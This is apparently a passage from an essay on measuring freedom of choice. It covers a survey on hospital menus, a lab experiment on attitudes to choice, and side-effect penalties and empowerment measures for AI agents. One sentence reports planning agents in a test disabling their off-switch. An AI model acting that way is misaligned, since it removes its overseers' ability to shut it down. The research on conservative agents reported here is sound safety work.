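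People don't always agree in this way, though. Garnett also imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for the licence. He thinks it clear that this state offers a large number of options but very little range. A supporter of the law might answer that marriage is one option, which everyone already has. The disagreement about how many options there are is then part of the moral disagreement. The same could happen if a state licensed ten Lutheran churches and nothing else, and people disagreed about whether its citizens had ten religious options or one. The relevance judgement is least controversial for transport, where little depends on it, and most controversial for religion and family life, the areas that liberals cited as reasons for wanting a neutral measure.

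Garnett responds by measuring both variety and number, and giving number more weight the less we trust our classification of options. He admits that number sometimes matters very little. A person choosing from 500 identical cans of Coke has hardly any more freedom worth having than a person choosing from 50. But number guards against a biased classification only if the list of options is itself unbiased, and the splitting cases show that the list can be biased too. In the marriage case, counting every font separately would favour the state that Garnett criticizes.

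Sugden (2010) goes further in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, holding that any measure based on the contents of a person's opportunity set misses the open-ended side of opportunity. He proposes a conception of opportunity that doesn't require anyone to specify the set, and would frame questions of fair distribution in terms of real income. This avoids having to list options, but it doesn't distinguish between Jill with only one job open to her and Jill with the same job and salary but many other jobs she could have taken.

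## What people say when asked to compare sets of options

Much of the dispute over quality rests on examples such as Sen's wonderful and dismal menus, and each side expects readers to share its judgement. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own judgements.

### Fifteen pairs of menus

A survey in March 2021 covered 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who are identical in all respects and need a low-risk operation followed by four days in hospital. Their insurance plans offer different hospitals. All the hospitals are equally good at surgery, but an independent agency has rated each from 1 to 100 for its staff and comfort. A hospital written as (80, 75) scores 80 for staff and 75 for comfort.

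For each of 15 pairs of menus, participants answered three questions: which man has more freedom of choice, which hospital is best, and which man has the better insurance plan, all things considered. The first question is about freedom and the third about the value of the whole menu, so a person can answer them differently. The table lists the ten pairs in which one menu was longer, with the percentage of participants who favoured the longer one.

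| Shorter menu | Longer menu | More freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 75) | The same, plus (71, 89) | 79 | 60 |
| (69, 91), (71, 89) | The same, plus (70, 90) | 73 | 52 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | The same, plus (80, 75) | 75 | 60 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | The same, plus (68, 88) | 67 | 41 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | The same, plus (60, 60) | 64 | 36 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | The same, plus (20, 30) | 55 | 25 |
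| (80, 75), (95, 95) | The same, plus (71, 89) | 68 | 25 |
| (81, 92) | (79, 90), (77, 91), (80, 87) | 73 | 29 |
| (81, 92) | (80, 80), (69, 91), (71, 89) | 73 | 28 |
| (81, 92) | (70, 70), (50, 71), (72, 65) | 69 | 16 |

In every pair, a majority thought the longer menu gave more freedom, even when the extra hospital was very bad. Opinions about which plan was better depended much more on quality. When the extra hospital was rated (20, 30), 55 per cent thought adding it increased freedom, but only 25 per cent thought it improved the plan, and 28 per cent thought it made the plan worse.

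Almost as many people said the near-duplicate in the second row added freedom as said so of the different hospital in the third. *Freedom Counts*, the working-paper version (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), treats two hospitals as similar if neither rating differs by more than one point. By that standard, (70, 90) is similar to both hospitals already on the menu, so Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting groups predicts no gain in freedom. Only 21 per cent of participants agreed. But this is a weak test of the complaint about near-duplicates, because two hospitals with almost the same ratings are still two places, perhaps in different towns, and differ much more than a red car and a blue one.

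In the other five pairs, the menus were the same length. In three of these, each man had only one hospital, which tests the no-choice axiom directly. When the hospitals were (80, 80) and (60, 60), 55 per cent said the two men had the same freedom, and 42 per cent said the man with the better hospital had more. So only a small majority agreed with the axiom that Foster thought mainly responsible for the counting rule.

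The answers also bear on independence, the axiom that Pattanaik and Xu themselves blamed. Three of the pairs form a sequence in which both menus gain the same hospital at each step:

1. (80, 80) against (70, 90): 65 per cent said the men had equal freedom.
2. Both menus gain (80, 75): 63 per cent.
3. Both menus also gain (81, 91), which is better on both ratings than anything else available: 72 per cent.

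The independence axiom implies that nobody's answer should change. Between the second and third steps, at least 9 per cent of participants must have switched from seeing a difference to seeing none. Foster weakened the axiom to allow for this pattern. Carelessness may explain some of the changes, but random mistakes would not obviously favour a tie.

Responses to the four menus that add a hospital to (70, 90) and (71, 89) give stronger evidence. The counting axioms imply that any extra hospital adds the same amount of freedom, but the share of participants who agreed that it added any freedom fell from 75 to 55 per cent as the extra hospital got worse. At least a fifth of participants therefore answered differently depending on which hospital was added.

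### Which rules the answers fit

Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's 15 answers with the predictions of 23 rules, including most of those described so far. They assumed that each person follows one rule but sometimes answers at random. If the chance of a random answer is ε, the rule's predicted answer has probability 1 − 2ε/3, because a third of random answers match the prediction by luck. For each person, they looked for the rule and ε that made the answers most likely.

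When a rule makes one prediction for each pair, this means choosing the rule that matches the most answers. If a rule matches 14 of the 15 answers, the best estimate of ε is 0.1, which implies an average of 1.5 random answers, one of which doesn't match the rule. The table shows the percentage of participants whose answers fitted each type of rule best.

| Type of rule | Freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
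| Number of options | 68 | 16 |
| Best option | 11 | 37 |
| Possible preferences | 3 | 16 |
| Other rules | About 18 | About 31 |

For freedom, the 68 per cent comprises:

- 38 per cent who fitted the plain counting rule;
- 20 per cent who fitted rules that put number first and use quality to break ties;
- 8 per cent who fitted a weaker rule on which a longer menu never gives less freedom;
- about 2 per cent, by subtraction, who fitted the rule that ignores near-duplicates.

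People in the second group reject the no-choice axiom, because they think that when two menus each have one hospital, the better hospital gives more freedom. The 68 per cent is therefore evidence that most people consider the number of options first, but much weaker evidence that quality is irrelevant to them.

The average ε was 0.21 when people judged freedom and 0.30 when they judged which plan was better, so their views about freedom fitted the rules more closely. For 5,000 simulated participants who answered at random, the average was 0.70, and no rule fitted more than 9 per cent of them. People don't seem to have counted options just to finish quickly. Those who fitted number-based rules took a median of 700 seconds, against 586 for everyone else, and people who made obvious mistakes, such as preferring (60, 60) to (80, 80), were less likely to count.

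After adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics, the share of participants whose freedom answers fitted number-based rules ranged from 57 per cent in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal. The best-option and possible-preference rules together fitted the answers of less than 20 per cent of participants in every country.

Most participants thought that a hospital rated (20, 30) added freedom even when one rated (70, 90) was available. This conflicts with the possible-preferences approach, which many writers have defended. Ferreira and colleagues counted a preference as reasonable if it never favours a hospital that is worse on both ratings. No reasonable person would then choose the lower-rated hospital, so on this approach it adds no freedom.

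Ferreira and colleagues connect the popularity of counting with Foster's remark that counting is natural when nobody knows the chooser's preferences. That explanation doesn't fit their own survey very well. Participants saw the ratings and could tell without asking Mr Green that he would prefer (81, 92) to (50, 71). They counted anyway, as one would expect from people who think quality is irrelevant to how much choice someone has. The survey therefore gives little support to the argument that missing information justifies counting.

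### Valuing freedom for itself

The survey also tests whether people give freedom intrinsic value. Take two menus, C and D. A participant reveals that she values freedom for itself if she says that

- C gives more freedom than D;
- the best hospital on D is at least as good as the best on C;
- C is nevertheless the better plan.

The best-option rule cannot explain the third answer, because by the participant's own account C offers no better hospital. On average, participants gave the first two answers in 7.15 of the 15 pairs, and they also gave the third in 48 per cent of those cases. Of the participants who gave the first two answers for at least one pair, 85 per cent revealed an intrinsic value at least once.

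The 85 per cent of people is weaker evidence than the 48 per cent of cases, because a single random answer can make someone appear to value freedom. Suppose someone cares only about the best hospital but answers at random 30 per cent of the time, the average for the question about plans. A third of her random answers would favour the freer menu, so she would appear to value freedom in a tenth of the relevant cases. Over seven cases, she would do so at least once with a probability of 52 per cent. The result is still real, because she would do so three times or more with a probability of only about 3 per cent, and 58 per cent of participants did. Ferreira and colleagues also argue that mistakes are more likely to hide an intrinsic value than to create one.

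Participants were much less likely to prefer the freer menu when it meant giving up quality. When the best hospitals on the two menus were equally good, they preferred the freer menu in 56 per cent of cases. When the freer menu's best hospital was worse, they preferred it in 27 per cent of cases, and only 34 per cent of those who faced such a case ever did so. When the freer menu had three mediocre hospitals and the other had the excellent one, they preferred the freer menu in 16 per cent of cases. Most people, then, seem to value freedom, but not very much compared with a better hospital.

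Some of this value might still be instrumental, since a patient may not yet know what he will want. Ferreira and colleagues answer that this can't explain why people welcome a hospital that is worse on both ratings. Among those who thought that adding (20, 30) increased freedom without improving the best hospital available, 49 per cent still preferred the plan that included it. They also think it unlikely that participants wanted a hospital closer to home when the extra one is so bad. A participant might have thought that a third hospital would help if the other two were full. The instructions rule out differences in surgery, but in everyday life choosing a hospital doesn't guarantee a bed.

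### A laboratory result that points the other way

In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) found that people valued a menu less than the best option on it. Both researchers also worked on the hospital survey. Le Lec (2019) reprints the accepted version, with the details of the experiment, in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*.

The experiment offered 72 students in Rennes menus drawn from four websites: those of the newspaper *Le Monde* and the television channels TF1, M6 and Arte. Each student stated how much money she would want instead of access to each of the 15 possible menus. The computer then drew one menu and one price at random. If the price was below her valuation, she chose one website from the menu and spent 30 minutes on it. If it was above, she took the money and spent the 30 minutes in front of a blank screen. Everyone had to stay for the half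 hour, so nobody could use the money to buy a better choice of entertainment during that time.

The students valued the average menu at €2.20, about 45 cents less than its best website when they priced that website separately. Other ways of identifying the best website gave gaps of 26 and 33 cents. Adding a website that was not the best lowered a menu's value by about 10 cents on average. About half the students disliked choice on average, and 25 to 30 per cent liked it.

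Part of the gap is statistical. Stated prices contain errors, so the highest of several tends to be too high, which exaggerates the value of the best website. Le Lec and Tarroux tested for this with regressions and found that longer menus still lost value relative to their best website.

They offer two explanations. The first is that students may have feared choosing badly when the time came. In an invented example, *Le Monde* is worth €3 to a student and TF1 €1, and she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will give in and watch TF1. A menu of the two is then worth €2.60 to her. Adding Arte, worth €2.80, could raise the menu's value by making her less likely to watch TF1. This fits another finding of the experiment, that an extra website raised a menu's value if it was worth more than the menu itself. The fear may not have been justified, since in all 16 cases where a student chose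 from a menu of several websites, she picked the one she had valued most. The second explanation is that students may have valued each menu as a rough average of its contents, without working out that they would take only the best.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the contrast with their survey to who imposes the limits. The students restricted their own menus, so their freedom was arguably never at stake, and the danger of choosing badly was more obvious to them. In the survey, an insurance plan limited somebody else. *Freedom of choice or paternalism?*, by Le Lec and Tarroux, reports an experiment that compares choosing for others with choosing for oneself. People choosing menus for others tended to include extra options even when these would not lead to a better choice. When they chose for themselves, they were more willing to take a smaller menu if they were unlikely to use the extra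 option. This supports part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause is having to make the final decision or having set the limit oneself, since both change between the roles.

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that people's attitudes to choice varied from one menu to another, depending on their preferences over the options. The two studies above may therefore not describe a general attitude.

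The laboratory result doesn't contradict the survey's finding about freedom, because nobody asked the students which menu gave them more freedom. A student could think that four websites gave her more freedom than one and still pay to avoid the decision. The experiment does cast doubt on whether more freedom makes a menu worth more to the person who has to choose from it.

### Whether quality belongs to freedom or to its worth

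Most participants in the survey seem to separate the amount of freedom from its value, as Cote does. When one man's plan offered three mediocre hospitals and another's offered a single excellent one, 69 per cent said the first man had more freedom, and 16 per cent said he had the better plan. So more than half must have thought he had more freedom but not the better plan.

Sen could cite the 42 per cent who saw more freedom in one good hospital than in one bad one, and the finding that fewer people thought an extra hospital added freedom as that hospital got worse. Quality affected the answers in the direction he would expect, though for most people it never outweighed the number of options. Some of the participants influenced by quality may have been judging which man was luckier rather than which had more freedom. The effect of question order hints at this, since 34 per cent of participants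 who had to name the best hospital before answering about freedom fitted the plain counting rule, compared with 42 per cent of those who answered about freedom first. Thinking about quality seems to have affected some people's judgements of freedom. But most of the disagreement remains when the freedom question comes first, so it would be a mistake to dismiss everyone who disagrees with the counting rule as confused.

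The three rankings that Barberà and colleagues distinguished, for a chooser who prefers x to y, help to describe the results. When asked about freedom, people most often gave answers that fit {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y}, where only the number of options matters. When asked which plan was better, nearly everyone ranked {x} above {y}, but people disagreed about whether adding a worse option improves a menu. When the worse hospital was (68, 88), 41 per cent said it did and 45 per cent said it made no difference. Much of the disagreement between the counting rule and the best-option rule therefore disappears when people answer the two questions separately. The best-option rule poorly matches their answers about freedom, and the counting rule poorly matches their answers about which plan is better. People still disagree about whether a single good option gives more freedom than a single bad one, and they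 are split almost as evenly as economists are.

### From ordinary judgements to a measure

The survey asked about hypothetical plans for other people, and participants neither gained nor lost anything by their answers. They also seem to have relied on their own preferences among hospitals. It is unclear whether they would pay for extra freedom for themselves, and the website experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would.

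No menu had more than three hospitals. This matches some real policies, since the number of hospitals that patients in Britain's National Health Service can choose from has varied between one and five. But we can't tell from the answers whether people would keep counting options up to thirty or stop at three, as someone who thinks people need only enough options would. Hospitals are also an unusual case, because quality matters a great deal and few people would think that choosing one expresses who they are. The answers might differ for careers, religions or newspapers.

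The survey labelled the hospitals A, B, C and D, so participants never had to decide what counted as one option. Their answers therefore don't show whether people would count Ann's train carriages, or the many fonts a state offers couples for a marriage licence, as separate options.

Even a clear majority would not settle which measure is correct. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish how people rank menus from how anyone should rank them, and claim only that the first question can inform the second, for example by indicating which rules a democratic public would accept. Someone who rejects the no-choice axiom for a reason, as Foster does, need not accept it just because 55 per cent of participants agree with it. The survey matters more for arguments that rely on readers reacting to an example in a particular way. Sen's case against counting relies partly on such an argument, and most participants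 did not react as he expected.

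## Keeping options open with advanced AI: what the proposed measures count

Some computer scientists want an AI system to finish its task without eliminating other possibilities. Some philosophers want humanity to put off its largest decisions until it has thought about them carefully. Both groups want to keep options open for people whose future preferences are unknown, so they need to tell a large loss of options from a small one without a preference ordering.

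### Penalties for closing off possibilities

In reinforcement learning, developers give an AI agent a numerical reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most. If the reward is only for carrying a box across a room, the agent has no incentive to avoid a vase in its way. The developers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would have to foresee every other kind of damage too. Researchers call such damage a side effect.

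One early remedy was to penalize the agent if it could no longer return to the state it started from. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that this penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their own measure, relative reachability, compares the current state of the world, s, with the state s′ that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action:

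penalty = (1/|S|) × the sum, over every state x in S, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, and R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is the agent's best chance of ever getting there. In another version, R also falls as the number of steps needed to get there rises. The penalty is the average amount by which states have become harder to reach, and states that have become easier to reach do not reduce it. The agent earns its task reward minus a constant times the penalty. With a suitable constant, it walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

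Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary goals that the designer supplies. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, the penalty for a is

the sum, over every auxiliary goal i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

This penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In one test, planning agents penalized only for losses disabled their off-switch, while an agent with the full penalty left it alone.

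Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They gave the agent a bonus for still being able to do a future task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of its bonus that depends on putting flowers in it.

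### An experiment in small grid worlds

The 2020 paper tested this bonus on agents that move around a small grid. In the first environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it, and the agent can interfere by taking the dish off the belt. In the second, a vase stands on the shortest path. In the third, the agent must move a box, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the last two, the agent collects two or three coins and may trap boxes along the way. The table gives the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (the other environments) per episode at the end of training.

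| Bonus added to the task reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For all future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For future tasks that are possible by default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

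The bonus for returning to the start stops working once the task requires something irreversible, such as collecting a coin, because the agent then loses the bonus however carefully it treats the boxes. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three coins, and the neural network that replaced it was less reliable.

When the agent got a bonus for all future tasks, it took the sushi away from the person, because no later task could involve sushi that someone had eaten. People generally use up an option by choosing it, so an agent that keeps as many options open as it can will sometimes stop people from choosing. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by leaving out tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. They left open how to choose the default. Their 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road. If the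 default is doing nothing, the car crashes, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

The experiment shows that an agent can avoid damage that nobody has listed for it. But the agent never had to choose between losing something trivial and losing something important in any environment, so the results are little evidence of whether the method measures options well.

### Ten states

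None of these papers compares its measure with economists' rankings of freedom, but the simplest version of relative reachability agrees with ranking by inclusion in giving no penalty if the agent can still reach every state it could have reached by default. Otherwise, the penalty counts the lost states and gives each the same weight.

Suppose there are ten states. Five are arrangements of the furniture in an office, one is a country that holds elections, and the other four don't matter here. If the agent makes all five furniture arrangements unreachable, the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5. If it makes elections impossible, the penalty is 1/10 = 0.1. Changing the weights reverses this order only if the state with elections has more weight than the five arrangements combined. With a weight of 0.4 for elections and 0.06 for each arrangement, the penalty is 0.4 for making elections impossible and 0.3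 for making the furniture arrangements unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people often care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggested adding weights that the agent could learn from human feedback. This is sensible, but the people who give the feedback then judge which options matter.

The penalty depends on how finely the designer describes each feature of the world, just as the count of Ann's options depended on whether the train's carriages were listed separately. This holds even if, as a defender might object, a state describes the whole world, so that elections belong to many states at once. If each state specifies both one of five furniture arrangements and whether the country holds elections, there are again ten states. Losing elections now removes five states, for a penalty of 0.5, but fixing the furniture in one arrangement removes eight,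 for a penalty of 0.8. In general, the penalty for fixing a feature with m possible values is 1 − 1/m.

Auxiliary goals don't solve the problem if the designer picks them at random. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. For the original ten states, this is Kreps's formula with goals in place of possible preferences. If an agent can reach k states and settle in whichever is best for a goal, it scores k/(k + 1) on average. Losing elections lowers this from 10/11 to 9/10, a drop of about 0.009. Losing the five furniture arrangements lowers it to 5/6, a drop of about 0.076, more than eight times as large. The designer chose no weights, but random goals treat all states alike, so the ranking matches the counting rule's.

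### Whose options the measures count

All these measures concern what the agent can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticize them for this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that the futures these measures protect are the agent's own options. The simplest version of relative reachability would not penalize an agent that locked everyone out of a building but kept the key, since the agent could still open the door.

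Other researchers measure people's options directly. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) defines another agent's choice as the number of states it can reach within n steps, which is the counting rule with a time limit. Empowerment, a more common measure, is roughly how much control, in bits, a person's actions give her over what happens next. Turner and colleagues object that it is too sensitive to how the actions are encoded. Krakovna and colleagues add that it can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another, so an agent could save the sushi and destroy a vase without changing its empowerment.

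Heitzig and Potham's measure is the closest to the economists' work. They first set it out in 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they say that it "basically counts" the goals a person can achieve. If C(g) is her chance of attaining goal g, reduced for delay, her power is

log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g)^ζ.

They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, each outcome has a probability of one half if she picks its toss, and her power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

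In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, three of which closely resemble Pattanaik and Xu's, although the paper doesn't make this comparison. Neutrality requires power to depend on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Power must rise whenever a goal becomes more attainable, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect how they compare. A person who can be sure of any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so the formula ranks such situations by the number of goals. If the ten states are a person's goals, losing the five furniture arrangements reduces her power by one bit, and losing elections reduces it by about 0.15 bits.

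Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as goal-agnostic because the AI system never estimates what a particular person wants. They prefer this to a list of fundamental capabilities, which they say is difficult to compile. But someone still has to supply the set of possible goals. They hope to derive it from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have, which would bring in common human interests, as Garnett's example of the poet and the pitcher did. In their 2025 paper, they also advise against treating each state as a separate goal, partly because the measure would give poor results when the AI system's model of the world became more detailed. Broader goals reduce the problem, but "elections take place" and "the chairs face the window" would still count as one goal each if both were on the list.

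Anyone measuring people's options must also decide whose options to count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the others. Across all the layouts, the bystander did better at her own task and the user did worse.

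Recent methods for language-model agents rely more openly on human or learned judgements of what matters. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to bring people to the points where they have a real decision to make, which it identifies by how uncertain a language model is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts the penalty's strength to control how often the agent breaks the limits. Whoever supplies the scoring functions decides what counts as a serious loss. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), other researchers argue that the software tools an agent uses should come with information about their effects. Someone must then decide which effects to record.

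*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives a practical reason for this shift. The older measures require the environment's states to be observable, but advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe.

### Postponing the ultimate questions

The philosophers' proposal concerns humanity as a whole. Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over the next hundred years, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. According to a review of his book *The Precipice*, he recommends that humanity first make itself safe from such catastrophes and then enter a "Long Reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage in which Ord imagines people free to contemplate "the range of futures that lie open before us".

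The philosopher William MacAskill defends the same idea in an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He argues that earlier generations were wrong about serious moral questions and that we probably are too, so we should give weight to "moral option value", the benefit of being able to act on what we later learn. The case for keeping both teaching and engineering on Jill's menu is similar, though she may change her mind about what she wants rather than about what is right.

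MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass because people can shape it now but it may soon set. He worries about "value lock-in", which could happen if the world's cultures converge too early or if an advanced AI system enforces its own values or those of one group. In *Beyond existential risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi add that institutions and the distribution of power could also become fixed. They reject the view that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority, because it assumes that nearly all futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible.

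The 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, from the research organization Forethought, is more specific about what to do. Under the heading of keeping our options open, it discusses preventing autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, governing the use of space, making explicitly temporary commitments, and slowing any sudden acceleration in AI progress. In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls the aim "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society is heading towards a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. *Why viatopia is important* quotes his suggestion that such a society plausibly has four features: very low existential risk, room for many moral views to flourish, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

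Viatopia is meant to be neutral about the destination, but it favors some ways of getting there, and MacAskill's four features don't suggest that he thinks otherwise. A person who believes that scripture has already settled how everyone should live, for example, has little reason to want many moral views to flourish. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* claims that the case for putting future generations first holds under many moral frameworks, and lists "keeping options open" as one of them. On that description, keeping options open is one of several moral positions rather than neutral between them.

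Counting also can't tell us how open the future is. Inclusion does rank some losses. If humanity survives, it could still die out later, but it could not return from extinction, so the futures open after extinction are only some of those open before. The same holds for a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, if a free society could still fall under one. But inclusion also implies that safeguards reduce our options, because a society that has made extinction and autocracy impossible has fewer possible futures. One could reply that extinction would be an accident and that nobody sensible would choose it. That is surely right about extinction, but it is a judgement about which options are worth having.

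MacAskill's own view of the future makes the number of open futures an especially poor guide. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best future may be an extremely narrow target. Suppose a thousand futures are possible and only one is close to the best. If we judge only by whether a near-best future is still possible, closing 500 of the others would do no harm, but closing that one would be a disaster, even though 999 futures would remain open.

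Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the argument. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on an academic blog, calls three of its claims contentious: that society is now relatively easy to shape, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. If these claims are false, preserving options is less urgent, but the question of which ones to preserve remains. Another objection is that an AI system that shared human aims could speed up the reflection enough that it need not be long, and that people would have to settle most questions about values before building such a system. This is a serious problem for the order of events Ord proposes, because the system must have some aims while people are still reflecting.

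### Whether a short list is enough

The best argument for both proposals is that a few options are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before she knows what she wants to do, and to higher ground, which lost travellers should look for even if they don't know which way to go. Turner and colleagues found something similar in their grid worlds, where five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. They would have needed an enormous number if the ability to pursue one goal had nothing to do with the ability to pursue another.

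This also suggests a better answer to the example of the ten states. Elections are valuable partly because a society uses them to change course. If six of the ten states become unreachable without elections, losing elections lowers the measure by 0.6, while losing the five furniture arrangements still lowers it by 0.5. Elections therefore matter more, even though every state has the same weight. A socialist, a libertarian and a monk may disagree about the best future, but each needs people to be alive and society to be able to change its mind if his side wins the argument. A short list containing survival, the ability to correct mistakes and the absence of permanent rulers would then be justified in the same way as Foster's ranking of effective freedom, by agreement among people who want different things.

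I think this argument succeeds for the largest losses but is weaker elsewhere, because options that serve most purposes can obstruct a few. Years of full-time schooling keep medicine and law open to a teenager, but they may rule out a career in gymnastics, which requires intensive childhood training. The grid-world result may also depend on how simple the worlds were. Nearly every goal there required the agent to be able to move about, so protecting one goal protected the others, whereas human aims often compete for the same land and money. Whoever draws up the list has to decide which aims to provide for and how many people may lose out. That takes much less than a full theory of what is good, but it is still a judgement about which options matter. The list also doesn't help with most of an AI agent's daily work, where nothing on the list is at stake but the agent must still choose between,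 say, deleting someone's old photographs and overwriting her tax records.
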